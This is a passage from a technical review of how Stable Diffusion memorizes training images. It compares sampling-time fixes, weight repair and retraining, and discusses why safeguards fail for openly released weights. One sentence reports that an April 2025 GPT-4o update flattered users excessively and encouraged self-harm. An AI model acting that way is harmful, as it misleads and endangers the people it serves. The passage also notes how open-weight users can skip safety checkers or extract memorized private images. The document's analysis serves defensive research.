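The term with $s$ pulls the image towards the altered prediction, and the term with $r$ pushes it away from the prediction that would lead to a copy. With $r=0$, this is ordinary guidance using the altered attention. With $r=s-1$, which is 6.5 at the usual $s$ of 7.5, the empty-prompt prediction cancels out, and the formula becomes Chen and colleagues' 2025 version with $\epsilon^+$ in place of the reworded prompt. The GUARD team used weaker repulsion, trying values of $r$ from 0.1 to 2 on version 1.4 and from 2 to 6 on version 2.0.

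GUARD identifies the triggers separately for each prompt, because the team found that no fixed rule covers them all. For exact copies on version 1.4, the end marker receives unusually high attention, as Ren and colleagues had reported, but several words often receive more. For template copies on version 2.0, the end marker receives less attention in the early steps than with ordinary prompts, so masking the summary tokens misses much of the problem there.

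At each denoising step, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network with the user's prompt and record, for each token $i$, the largest attention share $M_i$ that it receives at any image location.
2. Calculate $Z_i=(M_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values over all the tokens.
3. Treat every token with $Z_i$ above a threshold $\tau$ as a trigger and multiply its logits by a factor $\alpha$ below 1.
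4. Use the altered attention to compute $\epsilon^+$, and combine the three predictions.

The software processes the three predictions as one batch. It reduces attention only in the first half and the middle of the network, because changing the later layers lowers image quality.

Whether this is the surgical intervention the team describes depends on $\tau$. A threshold of 3 would pick out only extreme values, but for exact copies on version 1.4, the team searched values between 0.1 and 0.3, where any token slightly above the average counts as a trigger.

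For the main test, the team kept only prompts whose unaltered output scored above 0.7. This left 72 prompts for exact copies and 143 for template copies on version 1.4, and 96 for template copies on version 2.0. They tuned each method separately for each group and reported the setting with the least copying among those whose CLIP score stayed within a set limit. Each cell in the table gives the SSCD score, then the CLIP score.

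| Method | v1.4, exact copies | v1.4, template copies | v2.0, template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.875 / 0.346 | 0.776 / 0.219 | 0.735 / 0.215 |
| Random tokens | 0.328 / 0.263 | 0.617 / 0.187 | 0.543 / 0.183 |
| Optimised embedding | 0.115 / 0.267 | 0.545 / 0.188 | 0.260 / 0.183 |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.113 / 0.258 | 0.602 / 0.184 | 0.356 / 0.188 |
| Han and colleagues | 0.191 / 0.256 | 0.479 / 0.188 | 0.401 / 0.186 |
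| GUARD's attention change only | 0.109 / 0.282 | 0.530 / 0.185 | 0.193 / 0.184 |
| GUARD | 0.079 / 0.266 | 0.517 / 0.186 | 0.193 / 0.183 |

GUARD has the lowest SSCD score for exact copies and ties with its attention change used alone for template copies on version 2.0. For those template copies, the repulsion term improved image quality rather than SSCD, lowering FID from 246 to 213. Template copies on version 1.4 remain a problem for every method. Han and colleagues' method did slightly better than GUARD on them, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and GUARD's average of 0.517 is still above the looser threshold for a copy.

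Separate tuning for each group gives all the methods an advantage they wouldn't have in a real service, which doesn't know in advance what type of copy a prompt will trigger. On all 500 of Webster's prompts together, GUARD still had the lowest SSCD score on version 1.4, at 0.201, compared with 0.239 for Han and colleagues' method and 0.255 for the optimised embedding.

The loss in CLIP score for exact copies partly overstates the harm, because a copied image matches its own caption unusually well. Without a fix, the copies score 0.346, while version 1.4 averages 0.299 on a broader sample of its training captions. When the team tuned for the highest CLIP score within the permitted range, GUARD and the optimised embedding both reached 0.299, but GUARD had an SSCD score of 0.206 and the optimised embedding had 0.333. GUARD's attention change alone gave identical figures in that test, so the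 repulsion apparently contributed nothing.

The team also tested Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different network design. On the 39 prompts that gave an SSCD score above 0.3, GUARD lowered the average score from 0.337 to 0.168, and Han and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.200.

### Limiting the size of each step

*Broken Memories* began with the observation that memorized prompts often produced visibly damaged pictures under Stable Diffusion v1's default sampling routine, with oversharpened edges or broken textures. The paper traces the damage to unusually large changes in the picture between one denoising step and the next. DDIM, another common routine, produced clean-looking copies, but the same abnormal changes occurred during sampling.

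Their method first runs 50 ordinary prompts and records the mean and standard deviation, at each step, of the sizes of the change, the picture $x_t$ and the estimated final picture $\hat x_0$. "Size" here means the length of the vector that represents the compressed picture, not its pixel dimensions. If the change and the estimate both leave their normal ranges early in sampling, the method scales the estimate back to its usual size. For mild cases, it makes this correction only in the early steps and limits the size of $x_t$ when a change is too large. For severe cases, it continues to the end and limits both.

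On the 500 standard prompts, the method left no picture with an SSCD score above 0.5 and had the lowest FID of the methods compared. It took 1.757 seconds per picture, compared with 1.744 without a fix. The result is surprising for a method that mostly rescales numbers, because Joo and colleagues found that the direction of the guidance matters much more than its length. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since they changed only the guidance, but the result needs confirmation from another group.

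### Suppressing a few attention heads

Each cross-attention layer performs several attention calculations in parallel, known as heads. Lian and colleagues compared how each head distributes its attention when the model is given the user's prompt and when it is given an empty one. The more the two patterns differ, the more the prompt controls that head. In version 1.4, memorized prompts had especially strong control over a few heads in the first four of the 16 layers. Weakening the three most strongly controlled heads in each of these layers greatly reduced copying, while weakening the three least controlled heads changed almost nothing.

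Switching a head off entirely could also damage what it does for ordinary content, so their fix removes only the part of its output that comes from the prompt. If $H^c$ is the head's output with the prompt and $H^u$ its output without, the difference is $R=H^c-H^u$, and the corrected output is

$$\tilde H^c=H^c-\lambda\,\frac{\langle H^c,R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R$$

The fraction measures how much of $H^c$ lies in the direction of $R$. With $\lambda=1$, the formula removes that part completely.

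On version 1.4, this lowered the average SSCD score from 0.512 to 0.158 and the CLIP score from 0.301 to 0.259. On version 2.0, the SSCD score fell from 0.631 to 0.266 and the CLIP score from 0.295 to 0.273. When Lian and colleagues treated the other 12 layers instead, version 1.4 copied more (an SSCD score of 0.218) and its CLIP score dropped to 0.193, so the early layers seem to matter most.

It is less certain that only a few heads are responsible. When the GUARD team changed attention only in selected heads, the SSCD score for exact copies fell to about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 when they changed all the heads. But they selected heads based on attention to the end marker, so they may have picked different ones.

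### Which method does best

None of these papers compares GUARD, head suppression and the step-size limits with one another. Each compares its own method with older ones and finds its own best overall. Asthana and Belagiannis tested their angle-based variant of embedding optimisation on a larger collection of 3,000 memorized prompts for version 1.4. This variant also led to less copying than Ren and colleagues' fix, at the same CLIP score and predicted visual appeal. A rival method based on the curvature of the model's probability distribution did about as well, but its score takes roughly five to eight times as long to compute.

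GUARD and head suppression can be roughly compared on version 1.4 because both teams ran all 500 of Webster's prompts. Each method lowered its CLIP score by about 14%, while head suppression reduced the SSCD score by 69% and GUARD by 62%. This comparison is only suggestive because the two teams' baseline CLIP scores differ. However, Lian and colleagues tested seven methods at four strengths each and found that theirs matched the prompt most closely at any given level of copying, on both versions. Head suppression is therefore probably the best current choice for balancing copying against prompt fidelity. The step-size limits have the lowest reported rate of copying, subject to the reservation above.

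The table gives run times in seconds per picture on version 1.4. The hardware differed between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | *You Don't Need All That Attention* | *Broken Memories* | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 7.6 | 1.74 | – |
| Random tokens | 7.6 | 1.75 | 5.5 |
| Optimised embedding | 9.2 | 2.47 | 3.0 |
| Ren and colleagues | 15.3 | 2.88 | 2.2 |
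| Han and colleagues | 12.1 | – | 4.8 |
| GUARD's attention change only | 7.8 | – | – |
| GUARD | 11.0 | – | – |
| Step-size limits | – | 1.76 | – |
| Head suppression | – | – | 2.2 |

Ren and colleagues' fix is the fastest method in one column and the slowest in the other two, where it takes up to twice as long as sampling without a fix. Multiplying one logit and masking others takes little computation, so the delay probably comes from how each team programmed the fix. The step-size limits and GUARD's attention change add almost no time. Memory use also matters to people with ordinary graphics cards. GUARD needs 6.5 GiB, close to the 6.2 GiB needed without a fix, while embedding optimisation needs 12.7 GiB and Han and colleagues' method needs 14.4 GiB.

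### The case for fixing copies during sampling

The researchers who develop these methods argue for them mainly because they take less computing than retraining. Chen and colleagues (2025) note that most experiments with training-time fixes use only about 10,000 LAION images, because fine-tuning on the full dataset takes too much computing. A sampling-time fix needs no training and works on existing models. The GUARD team adds that many developers build on someone else's model and never had control over its training. Developers can fine-tune a model to forget particular images, but each new set requires another round, and the team cites evidence that supposedly forgotten material can come back.

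The GUARD team also argues that its method has little effect on ordinary prompts. They applied their attention change to 200 ordinary LAION prompts, at the strength they had used against copying, and found no statistically significant difference in SSCD, CLIP or FID. If that holds more widely, a service could apply the change to every request without first detecting memorized prompts. This would avoid the main weakness that Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their own method, which is that it depends on a detector. However, the test did not include the repulsion term.

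GUARD assumes that memorized content can stay in the weights as long as the sampler keeps it out of the generated image. *You Don't Need All That Attention* defends this approach for services whose users can send prompts but cannot access the model itself.

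## What the public release of Stable Diffusion did to such safeguards

The GUARD team's defence depends on who runs the sampling code. On a hosted service, the operator runs it and the user receives only the picture. Someone who downloads a released model can run the weights with any sampling program they choose. All the fixes in the last two sections are part of the sampling program and leave $\theta$ unchanged, so the downloaded file does not include them.

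### The argument from control

Hintersdorf and colleagues used this point in 2024 to argue for repairing the weights. They grant that sampling-time fixes are viable in "a secure and constantly monitored environment", although determined users may still find ways around them. They argue that once a model is public, users can easily deactivate these fixes, which give no permanent protection.

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) put it more strongly, describing these methods as "limited to models behind APIs" because people who run an open model can alter the source code. (An API lets other software send requests to a hosted model.) The conference version, *Finding DoRI* (2026), calls the methods "useful deployment defenses" for models behind an API, but still not a permanent fix for models with public weights.

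The later wording is more accurate. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the fix, but it doesn't follow that many will. Programs that people run at home can also include the fix, and many users may never turn it off.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, apply the same reasoning to released models of every kind. They consider external filters worth publishing alongside the weights, but leave them out of their list of technical safeguards specific to released models, partly because users can trivially disable them.

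The operator of a hosted service can also block a newly reported memorized prompt for every user at once. Stability AI, which paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion, blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing pictures. In the English High Court of Justice case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped that part of its claim because the block had largely achieved what Getty could have won. But such a block works only where Stability's own software handles the prompt, and on somebody else's computer the same prompt goes straight to the model.

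Some people run Stable Diffusion themselves, and others use it through the website of a company that has downloaded the weights. That company controls the sampling code, so it can protect its customers with a fix at sampling time. But the model's developer cannot install the fix for such companies, so each has to do it itself.

### The safeguards that came with version 1

At first, CompVis gave the version 1 weights only to academic researchers who asked for them, on terms that forbade passing them on. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022), an update to the project's code, replaced those terms with a licence dated 22 August 2022 that lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the model.

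The sampling program described in the same update included a safety checker, meant to make explicit pictures less likely, and an invisible watermark that marked the results as machine-made. In the release notes, the developers advised against using the weights in services or products without additional safety mechanisms, so they evidently did not consider the weights safe by themselves.

Like a sampling-time fix against copying, the safety checker does nothing if a user's software doesn't run it. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by the Hugging Face user flishh, describes how the checker works in the later version 1.5. It compares each finished picture with a list of unwanted concepts, which its designers keep hidden so that people cannot easily work out how the filter decides. This secrecy makes it harder to get a picture past the checker, but only when the checker runs. The card lists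 five programs still in use that can run these weights, and a default setting in one of them has no effect in the other four.

The release had no comparable safeguard against copied training images. On the model card, CompVis only gave the address of a training-data search engine that might help people detect memorized images. Users therefore had to suspect a copy and search for the original themselves.

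### What a default setting does for different users

If a popular program switched on one of the better sampling-time fixes by default, it would protect users who don't know that the problem exists. An illustrator making a book cover, for example, doesn't want to publish somebody else's photograph but probably wouldn't recognise one. The illustrator has little reason to turn the fix off unless it slows the program down or makes pictures match their prompts less well. The full GUARD method is noticeably slower than ordinary sampling, so some people would turn it off to save time. Even with the fix on, the illustrator could still publish a copy that it failed to prevent.

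Another illustrator who is just as unwilling to copy, but uses a different program or a version from before the fix, gets no protection. To protect all such users, the developers of every program would have to add the fix, and their users would have to update. Repaired weights would help without any change to the software, but only if the illustrator downloaded them.

A third person might want the memorized image itself, for example to recover a private photograph. If they run the model on their own computer, a default setting would not stop them. The same fix would hinder them on a hosted service, because they could change only their prompts and the operator might notice repeated attempts. On their own computer, only weights that can no longer produce the image could stop them, and even those fail if they can still get the old file.

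The value of a default therefore depends on the harm. It helps a photographer a good deal if her main worry is that thousands of people will unknowingly publish her picture. It helps less for a patient whose medical photograph ended up in the training data, because one determined person is enough to do the damage.

### Copies, derived models and the withdrawal of version 1.5

A company can withdraw a model that it hosts. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to its chat model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned its users to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

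Runway, a New York company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 both started from version 1.2 and were trained on the same selection of LAION images, for 225,000 and 595,000 more steps respectively. Version 1.5 therefore probably memorized many of the same images as version 1.4.

The first attempt to remove version 1.5 came soon after Runway published it. Hugging Face employee julien-c announced in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, that Stability AI had asked for the model to be removed, calling it a leak of the company's intellectual property. Hugging Face put a notice on the page and waited for a formal request. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and that the model had the same open licence as its predecessors. Stability AI then withdrew the request, and the model stayed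 up.

Runway removed the page itself on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company said it had planned to retire research models and code that it was no longer actively maintaining. The pressure on Runway at the time was over child sexual abuse imagery rather than copied photographs, because LAION's index had included links to abuse images and people were using the model to make more.

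IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) attributes the removal to questions from its writers, campaigners who had been asking companies why the model was still available. Runway did not reply to them, and Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down. The removal came within days of an inquiry to Runway, but it may already have been planned.

By then the model had spread widely. IEEE Spectrum reports that it was downloaded more than six million times from Hugging Face in the preceding month, the most for any image generator on the site. The number of people who downloaded it was probably lower, since automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. Civitai, another site for sharing models, still offered version 1.5 after the removal, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

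Copies soon reappeared on Hugging Face as well. The community page *SD v1.5* had the model by 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway's page disappeared. In November 2025 it was still online and showed 2.36 million downloads. ZXC172's archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was online in July 2026 and points to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a match means that the weights are identical. The copy that flishh maintains was online in August 2026.

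The withdrawal caused some inconvenience. In 2025 a user named aki0327 asked for help in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* because the original address gave only an error message. A reply directed the user to the community page, which had the same content. The withdrawal never included the developers' own page for version 1.1, which was still online in mid-2026, with 69,003 downloads in the previous month.

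Derived models make a recall harder still, because they can reproduce training images even if every copy of the original model is deleted. The licence allows anyone to train the weights further and publish the result, and further training does not reliably remove the memorized images. In Webster's tests, described in the first section, two derived models produced at least as many exact copies as the original.

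### What a repaired version could achieve

Imagine that a developer published version 1 again with the memorized images removed from its weights. Let $u$ be the share of all pictures that people would go on making with the old weights, and let $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of copies among the pictures from each version. If people used both versions for similar prompts, the overall share of copies would be

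$$r = u\,r_{\text{old}} + (1-u)\,r_{\text{new}}$$

If the repaired model never copied and 60% of use moved to it, accidental copying would fall by 60%, and users of the repaired model would not have to keep any safeguard switched on. But this average does not apply to someone looking for a particular memorized image. That person will choose the old weights, so for them $u$ is 1 and the repair has no effect.

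The best time to repair a model is therefore before its release, when users have no old version to go back to. Kowalczuk and colleagues propose fine-tuning as a tool for developers who have found memorized images in a trained model and want to remove them before publishing it. Similarly, Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because a developer who has given only some people access can still change the safeguards or the release plan. Stable Diffusion went through such a stage, when only academics could request the weights.

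### What licences can do about old copies

Clause 2 of the licence in Esser's update grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, subject to the other terms, so the developers can't cancel permission to use version 1 just because they have a better version. Clause 7, however, requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model" and reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely or update the model electronically.

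The remote powers have little practical effect on a file on somebody's own computer, because an update arrives only if the user or the user's software fetches it. The duty to use the latest version could cover a repaired release, but it isn't obvious which model would count as the latest. Runway published version 1.5, and Stability AI published the later versions, which were new models rather than repairs of the old one.

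The RAIL Initiative, which promotes this family of licences, says the clause was meant for critical failures, where a new version would correct a serious fault. Some users objected that it could force them to adopt every new version, even a worse one, and a later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, left the requirement out. A narrower clause might have met that objection, such as one that applied only when a developer had identified a specific fault and published a correction. A licence for future models could include such a clause, but it would not change the terms for people who already have version 1.

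A licensor can also enforce its terms only against people it can find. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, argues that a credible legal threat can deter people who know the terms and have something to lose, but that no licence can restore all the control a developer gives up by releasing a model. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* page also acknowledges that written restrictions may not be enough for openly released models. A company selling pictures to the public would have reason to move to a repaired version, but someone trying to extract a private photograph at home would have very little reason to do so.

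### What hosts can do about old copies

Websites that distribute models have more practical influence, because most people get their weights from a few large sites. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose investigation had found the abuse images in LAION's index, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion, especially those that had no safeguards and were often used to make abusive images (Fortune, 2023). Existing copies would remain, but the model would be difficult to find for anyone who wasn't searching hard.

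That requires the sites to act together. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai acted alone, banning models designed to imitate real people under pressure from payment processors, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Sites also differ in their grounds for removal. Civitai told the campaigners in IEEE Spectrum that it would remove version 1.5 only on evidence of misuse, and a tendency to copy training images by accident might not qualify.

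A host that wanted to remove old copies could identify exact ones by their hash. Derived models have different hashes, so the host would have to rely on their descriptions or test them with memorized prompts. Researchers who study copying still need the unmodified version 1.4, faults included, and a host could offer it to them on a separate page with restricted access.

For ordinary users, replacing the old file with repaired weights would probably work better than deleting it. The sample code on the model cards fetches the weights by the name of their Hugging Face page. If the developer put repaired weights on that page, people running the code for the first time would get them without needing to know about the problem. When Runway deleted its page, those people had to find a copy elsewhere, and that copy had the original weights. Makers of derived models would still have to repair their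 own files or retrain their models from the repaired version.

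## Retraining Stable Diffusion on cleaner data, and what it costs

The most thorough way to repair the weights is to train the model again from scratch. The new run starts from random weights, so nothing the old model memorized carries over. Whether the new model copies images depends on which images and captions enter the denoising loss, and how often. A developer can change that before the run by removing duplicates from the data, or during the run by skipping images that the network shows signs of memorizing.

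Continuing from an older version would take less computing than retraining from scratch. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 both started from version 1.2, so a developer could repeat only that last stage with cleaner data. But version 1.2 was trained on the same duplicated pictures, so it may already have memorized some of them.

### Removing duplicates

The number of duplicates depends on how alike two pictures must be to count. The strictest test compares files, and Webster reports that about 500 million of the two billion LAION images behind Stable Diffusion v1 are duplicates by that test. Comparing pictures by their CLIP features, which are vectors that describe what an image shows, raises the figure to almost a third of the collection. LAION published these features with the dataset, so a developer can skip much of the computing. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers used a perceptual hash, a short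 code calculated from a picture's appearance that hardly changes when somebody resaves the file.

A looser test for duplicates removes more images. Webster cites SemDeDup, a method that finds pictures with nearly the same meaning. In its developers' tests, CLIP models trained on about half of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection, recognised images as well as models trained on all of it, or better. The result is encouraging, but CLIP matches pictures with text and doesn't generate them. An image generator might lose more quality if SemDeDup discarded most photographs of a common dog breed because they look alike.

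Webster nevertheless suggests a looser test for template copies, because a strict test treats the shop photographs with different carpets as separate images. A developer could also keep some repeated images and vary their captions. In the fine-tuning experiment by Somepalli and colleagues described in the first section, repeated images with varied captions led to less copying than no duplicates.

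### Skipping images during training

Removing duplicates in advance means guessing which images the model will memorize. Wen and colleagues proposed a filter that waits for signs of it. It applies their detection signal, the length $\Delta$ of the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, to each noisy training image and its caption. Each training step runs as follows:

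1. Draw a batch of images with their captions and add noise as usual.
2. Run the network on each noisy image with its caption and with an empty prompt, and compute $\Delta$.
3. Drop every image whose $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
4. Compute the denoising loss on the remaining images and adjust the weights.

Wen and colleagues reason that the network has already seen an image with a high $\Delta$, so skipping it in training should do little harm. If the network has partly forgotten the image by the next time it comes up, $\Delta$ may be below the threshold, and training uses the image again. In effect, the filter limits how strongly the model can associate a caption with one picture.

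The extra run with an empty prompt lengthened training in their test from 9 hours to about 10, which they describe as roughly 10% more. The increase could be larger in a full training run. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once and then works backwards through it, which usually takes about twice as much computing as the forward run. One more forward run could therefore lengthen training by up to a third if the graphics cards do little else.

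Ren and colleagues avoided this extra computation by using the entropy of the attention shares, which the network computes anyway. Their filter skipped images whose entropy was too high. Entropy changes with the amount of noise, so they set a separate threshold for each time step, starting from the level that 95% of known memorized prompts exceed. They then raised these thresholds by 10% to 35% to vary how strict the filter was.

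This rule would tend to make the filter skip the wrong images at the noisiest time steps, where memorized prompts have lower entropy than ordinary ones, as explained in the section on attention. This seems to have done little harm in the experiment. Ren and colleagues found that both filters reduced the average similarity to the training images to about 0.2 and hardly changed the CLIP score. Their own filter added no measurable time.

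### What the filters have not faced

Both teams tested their filters in short rounds of further training on data with planted duplicates. Wen and colleagues used the set described earlier, with 200 images repeated 200 times each among 120,000 others. Ren and colleagues repeated 200 images 50 times each among 20,000 others. Each planted image made up one in 800 training examples in the first test and one in 600 in the second. Among the roughly two billion images behind Stable Diffusion v1, an image with 100 near-duplicates made up only about one in 20 million.

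The planted images were therefore more than 20,000 times as frequent as such an image. They were also complete duplicates, so the tests don't cover templates, in which part of the picture varies.

Starting from a finished model also made the task easier, because Stable Diffusion had already learned to use captions, and Ren and colleagues could set their thresholds with prompts it was known to have memorized. A full training run starts without these advantages. A developer might switch the filter on later in training, or borrow thresholds from an older model with the same design, but neither team tried this.

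*You Don't Need All That Attention* argues that training-time fixes are blunt and may suppress harmless but rare visual concepts. This objection applies less to the filters than to a search for duplicates, because the filters respond to what the network has learned. But their signal measures only how strongly a caption determines a picture. One of the memorized prompts in Wen and colleagues' paper is for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa*, a nineteenth-century print that many users would want the model to know, and a filter treats it the same way as a private photograph. The CLIP scores in these tests could not reveal such losses because they covered few prompts and mostly ordinary subjects.

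### Whether removing duplicates worked

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the closest thing to a full-scale test, because its developers removed duplicates from the data before training a new model. Hintersdorf and colleagues searched version 2 and DeepFloyd IF, which was also trained on deduplicated data, and found no "properly memorized prompts". But Asthana and Belagiannis tested their detector on 219 memorized prompts for version 2.0, and several other teams have used the same set.

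The prompts come from Webster, who counted the copies that each model produced:

| Model | Duplicates removed | Exact copies | Copies of an image with a different caption | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Most of the contradiction comes from different uses of the word "memorized". Exact copies almost disappeared in version 2, but about half of the template copies remained. Webster mentions no exact copies for version 2 in the text but lists four in the table. Ren and colleagues also found only template copies in version 2.0, apart from very few copies of images with a different caption. If Hintersdorf and colleagues meant prompts that reproduce a whole image from any seed, their result is compatible with the others.

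The 219 prompts are also consistent with a count of only 25 copies, because the prompts probably far outnumber the distinct pictures. Many captions can lead to the same template, as with a series of product descriptions from one flooring company.

Version 2 still memorized some of its training images. The GUARD team found 96 prompts for which version 2.0 exceeded an SSCD score of 0.7, the usual threshold for a copy. The team classed these as template copies, but Hintersdorf and colleagues would have counted them as verbatim. In sorting the prompts for version 1.4, they counted a prompt as verbatim if its best match out of ten pictures scored above 0.7.

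The improvement may also be smaller than the table suggests. Webster searched two million captions for signs of copying by version 1 and tested version 2 on only the 30,000 most suspicious of them, so he could easily have missed an image that only version 2 had memorized. He tested DeepFloyd IF on just the 500 prompts that ranked highest for version 1, and Midjourney on about 100, which had to be entered by hand.

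A model looks much cleaner when researchers test it with prompts that an older model memorized than with prompts it memorized itself. On the standard 500 prompts, which version 1.4 memorized, GUARD reports an average SSCD score of 0.524 for version 1.4 and 0.333 for version 2.0. But in Lian and colleagues' results, given earlier, version 2.0 scored higher on its own 219 prompts (0.631) than version 1.4 did on its 500 (0.512).

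It is uncertain how much of the real improvement came from removing duplicates, because the padding also changed, as mentioned in the first section. Either explanation would account for the surviving template copies, since a search for duplicates tends to miss templates, and Ren and colleagues found that template copies depend less on the padding than exact copies do. In the controlled experiment by Somepalli and colleagues, avoiding duplicates reduced copying only slightly. Removing duplicates probably helped, but it is unlikely to stop the copying by itself, since version 2.1, which had both changes, still produced partial copies for some real users' prompts.

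### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, replaced the older network design with a transformer, and it seems to copy much less. In the tests described earlier, few of the standard prompts came close to producing a copy. GUARD notes, however, that Webster collected those prompts for earlier models. Given the experience with version 2.0, a low score on them is weak evidence that the newer model copies less.

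*Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers of recent models have begun to replace noisy web captions with descriptions written by other AI models, and it lists Stable Diffusion 3 among the models that benefited. If a model was trained on a shop's photograph mainly with a new description, prompting it with the shop's original caption may fail to reproduce the photograph even though the weights could still produce it.

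*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) gives an example from Stable Diffusion 3.5, also released in 2024. The model no longer reproduced a known template in full, but its output still had recognisable elements, such as a person in a specific pose. The researchers matched the distorted picture to its source using groups of template images found earlier with version 1.4. They warn against treating a failed reconstruction as proof that nothing remains. One example does not show how common such remnants are, and a shared pose could be a coincidence, but a standard SSCD threshold would probably miss such cases.

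Neither paper tested an open model from 2025 or 2026. A proper test would search the captions from the model's training data, as Webster did for version 1. Outsiders can't do that if the developer publishes the weights but keeps the data private.

### What a full training run costs

Training Stable Diffusion v1 took about 150,000 GPU-hours on A100 graphics cards, which would cost $600,000 at $4 per GPU-hour. On 256 cards, the run would last about 24 days.

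Sehwag and colleagues assume a lower price of $12 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, or $1.50 per card, which would reduce the cost of the same run to $225,000. The table applies both prices to the training times they list. FID compares generated images with photographs from a standard collection, and lower scores are better. GenEval checks whether images contain the requested objects in the right colours, numbers and positions, and higher scores are better.

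| Model | A100 hours | At $4 an hour | At $1.50 an hour | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 150,000 | $600,000 | $225,000 | 11.18 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 200,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 | 9.12 | 0.50 |
| PixArt-α | 18,100 | $72,000 | $27,000 | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| MicroDiT | 1,270 | $5,100 | $1,900 | 12.66 | 0.46 |

Better methods have lowered the cost much further than cheaper hardware has. MosaicML, a company that sold software for training AI models, replicated Stable Diffusion 2 for under $50,000. Sehwag and colleagues credit such savings to common techniques for efficient training. PixArt-α, a smaller model from 2023, needed about an eighth of the computing of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and had a better FID, although 10 million of its 25 million training images were proprietary.

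MicroDiT is Sehwag and colleagues' own model, which they trained for $1,890. It is a transformer that divides the compressed image into patches. The cost of training such a model is roughly proportional to

$$M\times N\times S$$

where $M$ is the number of images processed, $N$ the number of weights and $S$ the number of patches per image. The team reduced $S$ by hiding 75% of the patches at random for most of the training. Hiding that many normally harms the result, because the network never sees most of each picture. They therefore passed all the patches through a small additional network first, so that the remaining quarter carried some information about the rest. Short stages without hidden patches followed, at low and then at higher resolution.

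The result, MicroDiT, is a different model from Stable Diffusion, with about a third more weights, though it activates only some of them for each patch. It was trained on 37 million images, compared with roughly two billion for Stable Diffusion v1. It scores slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on GenEval and slightly worse on FID, and it can't write even simple words in a picture. Stable Diffusion 3 scores 0.68 on GenEval, far above all four models in the table.

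The cheap recipe may also lead to copying, which Sehwag and colleagues did not measure. Of the 37 million images, 15 million came from two collections of AI-generated pictures, one of them made with Stable Diffusion. Any copies among those pictures would have entered the new training data. The network also sees each image more often when the dataset is small, which tends to increase memorization.

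These figures are a poor guide to the price of retraining a much larger model. By the formula above, a model with ten times as many weights would need ten times as much computing for the same number of images and patches. For Stable Diffusion v1, that would raise 150,000 hours to 1.5 million, or $2.25 million at the lower price.

A filter raises the total only moderately. If Wen and colleagues' figure of 10% held for a full run of version 1, their filter would add 15,000 hours, or $22,500 at the lower price and $60,000 at the higher one. Ren and colleagues' filter would add almost nothing.

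### Costs outside the training run

The $1,890 covers only the final run. It excludes the many smaller experiments that led to it and the computing needed to compress the images and encode the captions. Sehwag and colleagues treat that preparation as a one-time expense because later runs can reuse the results, but a developer who changes the captions has to encode them again.

The original images may also be hard to collect, because LAION is a list of web links and links stop working. When Hintersdorf and colleagues examined the 500 standard prompts, 16 of the training images were no longer available. A developer who hasn't kept the old dataset therefore can't rebuild it exactly, and would also have to screen it for the abuse images that investigators later found through LAION's index.

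The computing needed to check the new model for copies varies widely with the method. The search in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, for example, generated 500 images for each of 350,000 captions. At 50 denoising steps per image, this required 8.75 billion forward runs of the network, or twice as many with guidance. Training version 1.5 processed 4.8 billion images, counting repeats, and each took about as much computing as three forward runs, for a total equivalent to about 14.4 billion runs. An exhaustive search can therefore use roughly as much computing as training.

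Webster's method takes thousands of times less computation. It needs one run for each of two million captions and four more for each of the 30,000 most suspicious, about 2.1 million in total, before a closer look at the best candidates. But it may miss copies that don't show the expected warning signs. To confirm template copies, Webster also selected suitable samples by hand before masking the parts that vary.

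A developer who relied on FID to check quality could release a cleaner model without noticing that users would like its pictures less. Sehwag and colleagues trained one version of their model on real photographs only and another on a mixture of real and AI-generated pictures. The two had nearly the same FID (12.72 and 12.66) and identical GenEval scores. But when GPT-4o, a model that can compare images, judged pairs of their pictures for one set of prompts, it picked the version trained on the mixture in 63% of cases and the version trained on real photographs in 21%.

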